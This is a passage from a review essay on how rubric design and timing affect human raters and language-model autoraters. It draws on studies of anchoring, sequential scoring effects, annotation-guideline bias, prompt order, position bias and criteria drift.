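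Later tests have given selective accessibility little support. FORRT's atlas entry for a study that supported it, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*, lists one replication, a failed one by Harris and colleagues in 2019. They ran four experiments with a test meant to identify the mechanism and a fifth with another method, and none supported selective accessibility. Röseler and colleagues consider the account falsified, partly because of a 2021 study by Bahník, who had earlier tested it with Strack.

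The stepwise account also has evidence against it. If people adjust from an anchor in steps, those with less time should stop closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people, and time limits did not strengthen anchoring in any of them. In the river study, people with a time limit finished in less than half the usual time but did not report feeling more hurried, so the limit may not have interrupted their thinking. Still, the results give developers little reason to expect that slower rating would reduce anchoring.

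So the effect of anchors is well established, but both leading explanations of it are in doubt. In one of the four studies, people saw a grid of letters and chose between two options instead of typing a number, and the anchoring effect disappeared. The same may be true of comparative judgment, since a rater who picks the better of two replies also has no number to adjust. But another study, which replaced typed numbers with a visual scale, gave mixed results. Judging letters in a grid is also very different from judging advice, and a sample reply could still change which of two replies a rater prefers.

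### A rater's own recent scores

A rater's own earlier scores could also act as anchors. If a rater has just given several high scores, the next score could be higher as a result, or the next response could look worse beside the good ones.

Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, looked for such effects in a 2011 English test that helped decide who could enter university in a Chinese province. Over five days, 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short essays, which a computer distributed at random. Scores of 16 or more out of 20 counted as high. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the share of high scores among a rater's previous nine predicted the next score, after allowing for the student's marks elsewhere in the test.

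An essay that followed nine high scores received 1.8 points more than an equally good essay that followed none. Nine high scores in a row are rare. In a more realistic comparison, between four preceding high scores and one, the gap was about 0.6 of a point, or 13% of a standard deviation. This is small for any one essay, but each point can matter to a student near the cut-off. The pattern appeared in 81 of the 88 raters. It was weaker in experienced raters and stronger in those whose scores more often differed enough from other raters' to require a third opinion.

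Either anchoring on recent scores or a change of mood would explain this. If a rater is generous on Tuesday afternoon and strict on Wednesday morning, high scores will follow high scores even if no score influences the next. The statistical model gave each rater one level of severity for all five days, so it could not fully separate the two explanations. A randomised experiment could separate them by having raters score the same essay after either strong or weak ones.

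Zhao and colleagues describe earlier experiments of that kind that found the opposite, with the same mediocre essays scoring higher after poor essays than after good ones. Most of those raters were untrained and marked only a few essays. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tired professionals with hundreds of similar essays to mark work almost automatically, and so drift towards their recent scores instead of comparing essays carefully. They also cite Attali's 2011 study of another large test, in which professional raters' scores again moved towards their previous ones, but less after a longer interval.

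Grading model outputs could produce either pattern. A new crowdworker with ten varied responses is more like the participants in the early experiments, and a full-time rater with hundreds of similar responses is more like the examiners. The examiners had scoring guidelines from the beginning, but their scores still depended on what they had just marked, so seeing the criteria first evidently does not keep a rater's standard constant for the rest of the day.

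### What each part of a rubric does

Different parts of the same rubric can anchor, prime and instruct raters. Scored examples are the most likely to anchor, which is partly their purpose. A developer who includes a reply with a score of 4 wants raters to give similar replies a 4. Anchoring becomes a bias when the example also raises the score of a reply that deserves a 2.

To distinguish anchoring from learning the standard, researchers could give all raters the same definitions but show one group examples that correctly earned 4 or 5 and the other group examples that correctly earned 1 or 2. If the examples only teach the standard, both groups should give new responses the same scores. If the first group gives higher scores, the examples have anchored it, and if it gives lower scores, the new responses have looked worse compared with the good examples. The groups might also have learned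 different things about the standard, since a good example shows what earns a 5 but not what earns a 1. Until someone runs this experiment, showing raters examples from every level is a sensible precaution.

Criterion names are the part of the rubric most likely to prime raters, though the replications suggest that the effect would be tiny. Higgins and colleagues' results also suggest that a name would matter only if it could plausibly describe the response. For example, "Reckless" might affect how raters judge a reply about mountaineering, but not one about trains. Researchers could test this by giving all raters the same definition of a criterion but calling it "Safety" for some and "Harm" for others.

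A difference between those groups could have a cause other than priming, however. If the definition is vague, raters have to rely mostly on the name, and they may reasonably read "Harm" as an instruction to look for damage and "Safety" as one to look for precautions. To isolate priming, researchers would have to put the names in an unrelated task, as Higgins and colleagues did, and leave them out of the rubric.

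Definitions, weights and deduction rules mainly work as instructions, so their effect should change when their wording changes. If a developer rewrites the definition of tone so that greetings no longer count as filler, Ana should stop deducting marks for "Happy to help!". If she keeps deducting them, habit or an earlier impression is affecting her score more than the current instruction.

The definitions and scored examples work differently, so a developer can show them at different times. Raters could read the definitions first, so that they know what to check, and see the scored examples only after entering a provisional score. Examples shown between reading an output and scoring it would probably still influence the score, because an anchor can act at any time before scoring. Showing them before raters read the output might not let the effect wear off either, since Mussweiler reported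 in 2001 that an anchor still influenced estimates a week later.

The provisional score might then become an anchor itself. That may be why the two teachers in Heidari and colleagues' study who scored first changed their scores so little, although their first scores may also have been nearly right.

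## Experiments on annotation guidelines in language processing

Labeling text for language datasets is very similar to rating. Annotators read guidelines, look at a piece of text and record a judgment, often hundreds of times. Experiments on their guidelines are therefore more relevant to the question about rubrics than experiments on rivers or jam, although hardly any varied when annotators saw the guidelines. It matters whether the guidelines changed the labels, and whether the new labels were more accurate or only more consistent with each other.

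### Words that leak from guidelines into data

The wording of guidelines can end up in the data. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined a collection of conversations in which trained assistants played a computer and asked people about their taste in films. The assistants' guidelines contained 324 words, 20 of which were forms of "like". The assistants used "like" in their first message in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of the users' first replies contained it too.

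People talking about films say "like" a lot anyway, so Hansen and Søgaard also ran a small experiment. Crowdworkers imagined that someone had asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and wrote a reply. They wrote 40 replies for each verb and were significantly more likely to use the verb from the question. Of the four comparisons that people confuse, this is the one between different wordings of an instruction, and everyone saw the instruction first.

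Repeating someone's verb is normal in conversation, so the result gives little support to the kind of priming that failed to replicate with hostile sentences. The crowdworkers were also writing rather than judging, but many rating forms ask for a written comment. If Ana's rubric has a criterion called "Filler", she may write "filler" where she would otherwise have written "chatty" about the same greeting. A researcher comparing comments from criteria-first and reading-first raters could easily mistake this difference in vocabulary for a difference in what they noticed.

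The repeated word also made a model look better than it was. Hansen and Søgaard trained a classifier to detect which sentences expressed a preference for a film, a genre or a person. On other conversations from the same collection, it scored 79.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Replacing "like" in the test sentences with "love" barely affected the score, but replacing it with "am out of this world passionate about" lowered it to 73.8. On 211 sentences from Reddit, the classifier scored 65.9. Swapping about a fifth of the uses of "like" in the training data for synonyms only raised the Reddit score to 67.5, so most of the drop on Reddit probably came from other differences between spoken conversations and online posts.

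Examples can influence annotators in the same way. In 14 benchmarks of language understanding, crowdworkers picked up patterns from the examples in their instructions and wrote many similar test items. Models then performed poorly on items that did not fit the patterns. If a rubric's sample response for a score of 5 is long, raters might similarly learn to give long responses a 5, regardless of the rubric's definitions.

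The order of items in guidelines seems to matter less than their wording. Hansen and Søgaard looked at about 900 conversations in which people booked cinema tickets. Each assistant had one of two sets of guidelines, which listed the film, the city and the cinema in opposite orders. The table shows how often each detail came up before another.

| | Guidelines list film, city, cinema | Guidelines list cinema, city, film |
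|---|---|---|
| **Film before city** | 75% | 57% |
| **Film before cinema** | 88% | 86% |
| **City before cinema** | 90% | 92% |

Hansen and Søgaard see a clear influence of the guidelines, but only the first row shows much of one. The city came before the cinema about nine times in ten under both sets of guidelines, presumably because most people would ask for a ticket that way. Ballard similarly found that position in a rubric affected some criteria more than others. The written order may have the most influence where people have no strong habit of their own.

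### Guidelines that change judgments

When people judge text instead of writing it, what counts as a better label depends on the purpose of the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction that Röttger and colleagues drew in 2022 for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. In *prescriptive* annotation, annotators must apply the one shared view of the task set out in the guidelines. In *descriptive* annotation, they can apply their own beliefs, because the researchers want to learn what those beliefs are.

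The difference between prescriptive and descriptive projects is close to the difference between having a rubric and having none. High agreement is a sign of quality in a prescriptive project, where everyone is supposed to apply the same view, but in a descriptive project, guidelines that made annotators agree would have erased the information the researchers wanted. If a developer wants to know whether users find the train reply friendly, a rubric that defines friendliness may make Ana's ratings more like the other raters' but less like the users' own opinions.

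Ruggeri and colleagues point out that even in a prescriptive project, the labels do not show whether annotators followed the guidelines. An annotator who labels a post "sexist" may have applied the written definition or her own idea of sexism. Agreement between annotators does not show this either, because annotators with similar backgrounds may agree without having used the guidelines. Bloxham and colleagues found the same problem among lecturers, many of whom marked without the written criteria.

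Ruggeri and colleagues propose hiding the labels from annotators, who would see only the definitions and pick the ones that apply to each text. The researchers would then convert those choices into labels by a fixed rule. Ana would tick "opens with a greeting that adds no information" instead of scoring tone from 1 to 5, and she wouldn't know how the tick affected the score. She therefore couldn't choose a score first and find a reason for it afterwards, which Ruggeri and colleagues suspect can happen when annotators report both a label and the definition behind it.

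The proposal is supported by argument rather than an experiment, and its claim to enforce strict adherence to the guidelines seems too strong. An annotator can guess which label a definition of sexism leads to, and she can also tick a definition because she dislikes the text. The method would work better for a rubric with many small criteria, where raters would struggle to work out how their ticks combine into a result.

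Guidelines can also change how much different groups of people disagree. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), people from four demographic groups marked the arguments in the same documents, following four guidelines. The gaps between the groups varied widely with the guidelines. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues attribute this to the characteristics of the groups rather than the complexity of the task.

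The study again compared different rubrics, and the guidelines clearly changed the labels. It is harder to tell whether any of them produced better labels, because a smaller gap between groups could mean that the guidelines were clearer or that they suppressed a real difference of opinion. The result still suggests that if reading the criteria first brought raters closer together in one study, it might not do so with another rubric or other raters.

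Labels can change even if the guidelines stay the same. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large sample of annotators labelled statements as hateful or offensive. Some answered the classification questions on one screen and others on two successive screens. Both the layout and the annotator's first language significantly affected the labels.

This experiment varies the form, like the ones on whether raters give the holistic score first, but it also comes close to varying what annotators know as they read. Annotators using a single screen can see every question before they answer any, while those using two screens answer the first question before they see the second. After one statement, however, the annotators using two screens know what the second question will be, so an effect that lasts through the task must have some other cause, such as annotators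 treating questions on one screen as parts of a single judgment.

Beck also found that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Their standard may have shifted, or they may have grown tired or used to the material. Like the drift among the examiners in Zhao and colleagues' study, this happened even though they had the instructions from the start. Researchers comparing criteria-first and reading-first raters should give both groups the same number of responses in the same random orders, because a difference in tiredness could otherwise look like an effect of the rubric.

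In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked labels they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a label if flagging an error meant they also had to supply the right value. A rater who reads the response before the rubric faces similar extra work, because she has to go back through the response to check a criterion she has only just seen. If people skip a correction to avoid typing a value, some raters will presumably skip rereading a long response.

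### More alike, but no more accurate

Autoraters make it much easier to separate agreement from accuracy, because researchers can have several models judge the same responses under many versions of a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) did this with five autoraters from three companies. They split each rubric into small criteria and had the autoraters pass or fail each response on every criterion. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement, guided by the autoraters' explanations. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

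Clarifying the disputed criteria raised agreement between the autoraters on a set of news summaries from 0.58 to 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting the other criteria left it at 0.57. The clarified rubric was better by the usual standard of agreement, but it brought the autoraters' scores no closer to those of three human experts. The rank correlation changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). If anything, the autoraters matched the experts slightly better when the model had rewritten the undisputed criteria.

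The clarified rubrics did not reliably raise agreement on two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general chat, and again they did not bring the autoraters' judgments closer to people's. The evidence that agreement can rise without autoraters getting closer to people therefore comes from a single dataset. The evidence for that dataset is strong because Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance.

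The way they rewrote the criteria may explain this. The editing model had access only to the autoraters' verdicts and explanations, not the experts' scores. Any examples it added came from responses on which all five autoraters had agreed. A rubric written this way can lead the autoraters to a shared interpretation that may differ from the experts'. The same could happen to human raters in a training session if they settle their disagreements by discussion and no one present knows the right answer.

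Huynh and colleagues edited rubrics only for autoraters and measured agreement with people directly. One edit, which they describe as reducing "positional bias", gave the autorater one criterion at a time, each in a separate request, instead of asking about all of them together. Despite that description, the edit did not change where the rubric appeared in the prompt.

Asking each question in a separate request made a large difference when the autoraters answered yes-or-no questions about whether a response had followed instructions. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.167 with all the questions in one request and 0.464 with separate requests. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.166 to 0.445. When asked everything at once, the autoraters leaned heavily towards "yes". That looks like a halo effect, although the models may also have been continuing the pattern of their earlier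 answers. For essays, separate requests helped much less, and sometimes not at all. Both models were old when the study came out, so newer ones may behave differently.

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) compared autoraters' scores with and without a patient-specific rubric. Four models scored treatment recommendations for imaginary patients with type 2 diabetes. Their average scores on seven questions all fell between 74 and 78 out of 100 without the rubric, and ranged from 27 to 66 with it. The rubric also made the gap between recommendations that a model had written with reference documents and those it had written without them 1.8 to 5.1 times as large, depending on the question.

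The rubric changed the scores, but the wider gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The reference documents and the rubric covered the same clinical criteria, so the recommendations written with the documents were in effect written with access to the rubric. The scoring method also differed. Autoraters with the rubric gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points, which the researchers added up, while those without it chose a number from 0 to 100. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubric's content from the effect of this change in format.

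### Why order matters to a model

An autorater receives the rubric and the response in a single text, called a *prompt*. The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. This list, the token's *representation*, records what the token means in its context. In most language models, the context includes only what came earlier. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the tokens, the representation of token number *i* is

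*h*ᵢ = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ᵢ)

and nothing after position *i* can change it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, give this as the reason that the order of a prompt can affect the answer.

When the rubric follows the train reply in the prompt, the model computes its representation of "13:45" before it reaches the rubric, so the representation is the same whether the rubric covers correctness, tone or spelling. If the rubric comes first, the model can process "13:45" as something to check. In this sense, a model can read the response in light of the criteria only if the rubric comes first.

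When the rubric comes after the response, the model can still use both to produce a score, because the score comes last. But it has to rely on representations of the response that it computed without the rubric, like a rater who took notes on a reply before receiving the rubric and then had to score from the notes.

The model always processes whichever text comes first without access to the other. If the rubric comes first, for example, the model computes its representation of "5: fully correct" without access to the response. This mechanism alone doesn't show which order is better.

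The best evidence comes from reading tests, and it favours putting the passage before the answer options. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 small models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Models that can use context from both directions scored almost the same either way.

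When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. Leaving the passage last but repeating the options after it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. The models apparently needed to process each option in light of the passage. The gap between the two orders was 21 to 25 percentage points for passages of roughly 200 to 300 words or tokens, but only 6 to 7 points for those of about 70.

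A rubric that describes what earns each score from 1 to 5 is like a list of answer options, and the response is like the passage they apply to. By this analogy, Ok and Lee's result favours showing an autorater the response before the rubric, the opposite of what the "13:45" example suggests. The analogy is imperfect because an answer option such as "in 1912" means little without its passage, whereas a rubric description such as "the reply is one sentence long" is clear before anyone has seen a reply. Putting the response first may therefore help more with vague descriptions of quality than with specific checks.

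Models also do not necessarily benefit from knowing what to look for. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests whether 16 models represented a word differently if a question about it came first. One prompt began "The last letter of the word" and then gave the word, while another gave the word before asking for its last letter. If the early question had directed how the models processed the word, the word's representation should have contained more information about its last letter, but it did not reliably do so. Changing "The word" to "In the word" affected the representation as much as asking the question early. Judging a response is very different from spelling, but the test shows that a model can have the criteria in advance and make little use of them.

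Both effects of order should be weaker if the model reasons in writing before it gives a score. The reasoning tokens come after the rubric and the response, so they can draw on both, much as a person can reread. In Ok and Lee's tests, reasoning step by step cut the gap between the orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points, and it removed 83% of the gap for a larger model from Google.

Another remedy is to repeat the whole prompt, so that everything in the second copy comes after the entire first copy. Leviathan and colleagues tested this on seven models in early 2025. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. With reasoning, it helped in 5 of 28 and hurt in 1. They note that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request themselves. The rubric's position should therefore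 matter most for cheap autoraters that output a score immediately, which developers are likely to use on millions of responses.

### The order of scores and criteria

The order of the items inside a rubric affects autoraters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with a five-point rubric, rearranging the score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in each position. A model that judged only by the descriptions would have chosen each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was biased toward the first, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias.

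When the autoraters scored several criteria in one request, the order of the criteria also changed the scores. The effect was significant in 58 of 60 tests and changed the average score on a criterion by up to 0.8 points out of 5. Ballard's undergraduates also scored criteria differently depending on their position. But people and models can show this effect for unrelated reasons, and even the six models differed in whether they favored the first or last description.

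These shifts can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each request, once using a fixed order of scores and once averaging over ten orders. The top response changed for 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of these changes may only have broken ties. A model given the same rubric ten times almost always returns the same whole number, so two good responses can both get a 4, while an average over ten orders rarely produces a tie.

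Averaging over different orders brought some autoraters closer to human scores, mainly those with a strong preference for one position. About two thirds of the benefit came from the first three orders. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced position preference by about a third. Scored examples can pull ratings towards their own scores, yet here they reduced a bias. Examples from both ends may pull in opposite directions and better define the scores between them.

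### Where to put the rubric in a prompt

Developers currently place rubrics both before and after the responses being judged. A prompt in *PReMISE* (2026), a method for improving the rubrics that autoraters use, lists the criteria before the two responses the model compares. Xu and colleagues put the score descriptions after the response in their first experiment and the criteria before it in their second. They did not compare the two placements, and their results can't be used to do so, because the first prompt asked for written feedback on a single criterion while the second asked only for scores on several. Baek and colleagues tried three orderings of the instructions in their prompt, but did not compare placing the rubric before the response with placing it after.

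No published experiment appears to move only the rubric, from before the response to after it, and check which scores are more accurate. This gap is surprising for autoraters because they avoid the main obstacle to testing people, who remember the rubric after the first response. A model starts each new prompt with no memory of the last one, so the same autorater can score every response in both orders. The experiment would also be cheap, since Han and Kim paid about $237 for 129,770 judgments, and at that price five autoraters could score 1,000 responses in both orders for around $18.

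Such an experiment would need responses with known faults, such as a wrong departure time, to measure accuracy as well as agreement. It would also need both models that reason before scoring and models that don't. The results would be a poor guide to human raters, because a model that scores worse with the rubric last may do so because it cannot go back and process the response again, whereas a human rater like Ana can reread it.

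## Whether criteria can be written before the responses are read

Sadler doubted that anyone could list everything that matters in open-ended work before reading it. Researchers studying language models have since raised a similar doubt, using the term *criteria drift* to describe how people's criteria change as they read more responses. If drift is unavoidable, a rubric written in advance will have gaps and mistakes no matter when raters see it.

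### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine people who build products with language models. Each used EvalGen, the researchers' own tool, which suggests yes-or-no criteria for a model's responses and writes automatic checks for each criterion. The user gives some responses a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

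GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses. Its task was to identify up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe them, without extracting hashtags. Seven participants started with criteria, mostly ones the tool had suggested, and two graded between five and ten responses first. The participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad response they hadn't expected. They also changed what their existing criteria meant. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how many responses fell short, they wanted to pass any response in which most of the names were proper nouns. A sixth participant said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike". This participant had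 to decide whether the rule against hashtags excluded the company or only the symbol.

Participants who graded outputs first still refined their criteria as they graded more. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging the outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, and compare the problem to the one courts face as new cases keep calling the standard into question.

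That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one short task, and the changes they describe have different causes. The question about "#Nike" came from an ambiguous instruction, which a careful author might have spotted by imagining a tweet with a hashtag, though other kinds of failure are harder to foresee. The change from "every name" to "most names" is more worrying, because the participants lowered the standard to suit the model. If Ana read twenty travel replies that were all three sentences long, she might decide that "one sentence" really meant "short", even though the user still wanted one sentence.

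### Criteria from the request, then from the responses

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria before and after people read model responses, to see what reading them adds. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person worked on three requests, such as one for dietary advice about Crohn's disease or a hint on an algebra problem. They first saw only the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good response. They then read three responses, each from a different model, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria or adding more. Five language models did the same task.

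The table shows the average number of criteria that people in the nutrition group wrote at the first stage, and added or revised at the second, for some of the themes.

| | Dietitians, request only | Dietitians, after responses | Lay users, request only | Lay users, after responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dietary information** | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| **Easy to understand** | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
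| **Visual formatting** | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| **Asks follow-up questions** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Personalisation** | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The dietitians, who had seen only the request, used their training to write detailed criteria such as limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. They wrote nothing about layout or ease of understanding until they saw responses.

At the second stage, people had no reason to repeat criteria they had already written, such as a dietitian's requirement that the response ask about the user's eating history. The lower numbers at that stage therefore don't mean that people dropped criteria. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the responses may also have narrowed people's attention, making some criteria seem more relevant than others.

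Many of the added criteria addressed faults in the responses. After one response recommended certain diets for weight loss, a dietitian added that responses should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. Another dietitian objected to "likely high" as a description of sugar content and wanted responses to say "high" whenever it exceeded a set threshold. Lay users asked for missing information, such as how many calories to eat. The models' new criteria seldom addressed faults or gaps and mostly described what the responses already contained.

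The criteria from experts, lay users and models also became more alike after they had seen responses. After reading a response that began by telling the user a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required responses to give that verdict right away. Lay users had wanted clear formatting from the start, and dietitians and models began asking for it after seeing examples. A dietitian had asked from the start for responses to identify the cereal's high sugar content, and one model added that requirement only after seeing a response that did so.

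The models' criteria sometimes conflicted with the experts'. One model's criterion called for an explanation of the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian added a criterion against using the term at all. In another case, a teacher wanted a hint to cover only the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the later steps.

### Learning from the responses or being led by them

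Szymanski and colleagues are unsure whether the changes were genuine drift or reactions to the particular responses people had read. They compare the second possibility to *overfitting*, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

The criteria that corrected faults look more like learning. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling already knew why she objected to it, and the response that recommended it showed her that the subject could come up. Criteria that praise something in a response are harder to interpret. For example, giving the verdict first may be good practice in all dietary advice, or it may just have worked well in that reply.

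The convergence does not settle the question, because everyone in a field read the same three responses, which could have taught them all something useful or misled them all in the same way. If half of the participants had read a different set, the criteria that appeared in both halves would be more likely to apply generally. No one spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing responses, so some additions may have come from having more time. Others may have come from the researchers' request to revise or add criteria. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria led to better scores.

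Reading responses is also a poor way to discover what they all lack. If three chatbots give dietary advice without asking about the user's medical history, a reader may not notice that they should have asked. The dietitians thought of follow-up questions mainly when they had only the request. This supports Szymanski and colleagues' recommendation that experts write criteria before seeing any responses and, if the budget allows, review some responses afterwards. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the full procedure.

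The train reply has the same problem. An author who had read only the request would probably list the correct time and the one-sentence limit. After reading the reply, the author might add "suggests checking live departures". That could be an improvement, since trains are often late. But the tip takes up an extra sentence when the user had asked for only one, so the author may have added a requirement for something appealing that broke the user's instructions.

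Even people who write criteria in advance usually have some response in mind. The dietitians and teachers wrote theirs by working out how they would answer a client or student. *RubricBench* and later work ask models to do something similar. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline a procedure in which a model sketches a strong answer and lists the most likely failures before it writes any criteria. Criteria writers then learn from real responses whatever they failed to imagine. Drift should be smaller for a writer who has read thousands of chatbot replies than for one who has read none, though neither study tested this.

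### Good and bad rubrics written in advance

The best evidence that people can write useful criteria in advance comes from *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Its rubric writers saw only the user's request. Two of them independently wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer combined the lists, keeping only what both supported. The team also spot-checked some rubrics against responses from outside the set.

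The two raters who judged 100 of the pairs picked the better response 92.0% of the time with these rubrics and 61.0% of the time with rubrics that Google's Gemini model had written for the same requests. Guessing would have given 50%. Gemini had not seen the responses either, so the gap cannot be due to when the rubrics were written.

A bad rubric can reverse a rater's verdict. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate, while the model's rubric called for correct arithmetic at whatever rate the response assumed. A rater who follows the human rubric prefers the response that asks for the rate over the one that makes up a rate of 3% and calculates correctly, and a rater who follows the model's rubric prefers the reverse.

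The drop from 92% to 61% suggests that raters follow the rubric they have, even when it is bad. If they had relied mostly on their own judgment and used the rubric only to justify it, changing the rubric should have made little difference. They could recognise the better response, since they usually did so with the human rubrics. They also don't seem to have overruled the bad rubrics often. Gemini scored 83% with the human rubrics and 54% with its own, so the human raters' lead shrank from nine points to seven with the bad rubrics. If they had used common sense to make up for those rubrics, their lead should have grown.

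This counts against the view that raters reach a verdict in their own way and consult the criteria afterwards, but two raters are too few to refute it. Their task was also clearly to judge by the rubric, whereas many of the lecturers Bloxham and colleagues studied felt free to mark without one. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric. The raters might have scored 61% unaided, in which case the model's rubrics did no harm and the human ones helped a lot. An unaided score that low is possible because the team chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The raters may also have scored higher with whichever rubrics they used later because they had already seen the pairs.

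Models have trouble writing rubrics mainly because they choose the wrong criteria. In *RubricBench*, five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched none of the human ones. Writing more criteria did not help. Szymanski and colleagues also judged models' criteria to be generic. The models wrote those criteria in August 2024, but newer work reports the same weakness. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models miss the fine detail of human rubrics for medical and research questions unless they see examples. *Rubricon* (October 2026) reports that models working unaided still write criteria too shallow to separate strong responses from weak ones, although its refinement procedure brings scores from their rubrics closer to those from expert rubrics.

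The 92% figure also applies to tasks that favour writing criteria in advance. Many of the requests involved code, science or explicit instructions, where an author can work out beforehand what a correct response must do. *RubricBench* acknowledges that yes-or-no criteria may not capture quality in creative writing, where Sadler's objection is strongest.

### When a rubric cannot tell the responses apart

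Expert rubrics did much worse in Yang and colleagues' study of legal work. The lawyers' comparisons closely matched the intended order of quality (mean rank correlation 0.908), but their rubric scores barely matched it (0.150). These criteria were also written before the responses. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, compiled the rubrics in 2024, and the researchers later used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write the responses.

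For each of the 30 tasks, Yang and colleagues told the model to write at an intermediate, good or excellent level on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The lawyers' scores on individual criteria seldom reflected the difference. Excellent and intermediate responses earned the same points on a criterion 75.4% of the time. The excellent response earned more 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

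One reason may be that the rubrics measured the wrong things. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items related to at least one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. A response could earn nearly full marks by mentioning every relevant clause of a contract, even if it analysed the clauses poorly. An author who had read some of these responses might have noticed that nearly all of them met certain criteria, and added criteria that distinguished between them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which discusses software for writing criteria, similarly argues that authors need to compare responses that deserve different scores, because reading them one at a time does not show which criteria distinguish them.

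But removing every criterion that current responses meet would be a mistake. If all the replies in a pilot give the right departure time, correctness doesn't help rank them, but it will matter as soon as a later reply gets the time wrong.

Pooling explains how comparisons could reach 0.908 even though a single comparison matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time. Each pair of quality levels in a task received about 17 comparisons. If each is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps much less when a rubric misses the difference between the responses, because averaging reduces random errors but not an error that all the raters share.

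The follow-up on length weakens the case for comparisons further. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after Yang and colleagues had replaced the weaker response with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had preferred the excellent response 70.3% of the time, and now did so only 43.7% of the time. The researchers used a simple model in which *L* is the advantage associated with being longer and *Q* is the advantage from everything else, both in percentage points:

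before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length was associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%) and assumes that rewriting the weaker response changed nothing else that mattered.

The model implies that, with length balanced, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent response 57.0% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubric scores in the main study, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments. The case against these rubrics is therefore weaker than the correlations suggest. The study also cannot show whether the rubrics would have worked better if their writers had read some responses first, because it varied the method of judging and not when the criteria were written.

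### The author's order and the rater's order

Criteria drift is a reason for whoever writes a rubric to read some responses before finishing it, but not for Ana to read a particular response before she sees the finished rubric. The two are easy to confuse because the participants in both studies of drift wrote their own criteria, so they could change the list when they learned something from a response. A paid rater usually works from someone else's list and can't add a merit she notices that isn't on it.

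A rubric's author can read sample responses before writing the criteria, and raters can still see the criteria before they read the responses they will judge. For example, the author might read fifty travel replies, find that some include useful warnings, and decide whether a warning justifies a second sentence when the user asked for only one. Raters would then know that decision before opening a new reply. If the author had written the rubric without reading any replies, showing it to raters after they read a reply would not fix its gaps.

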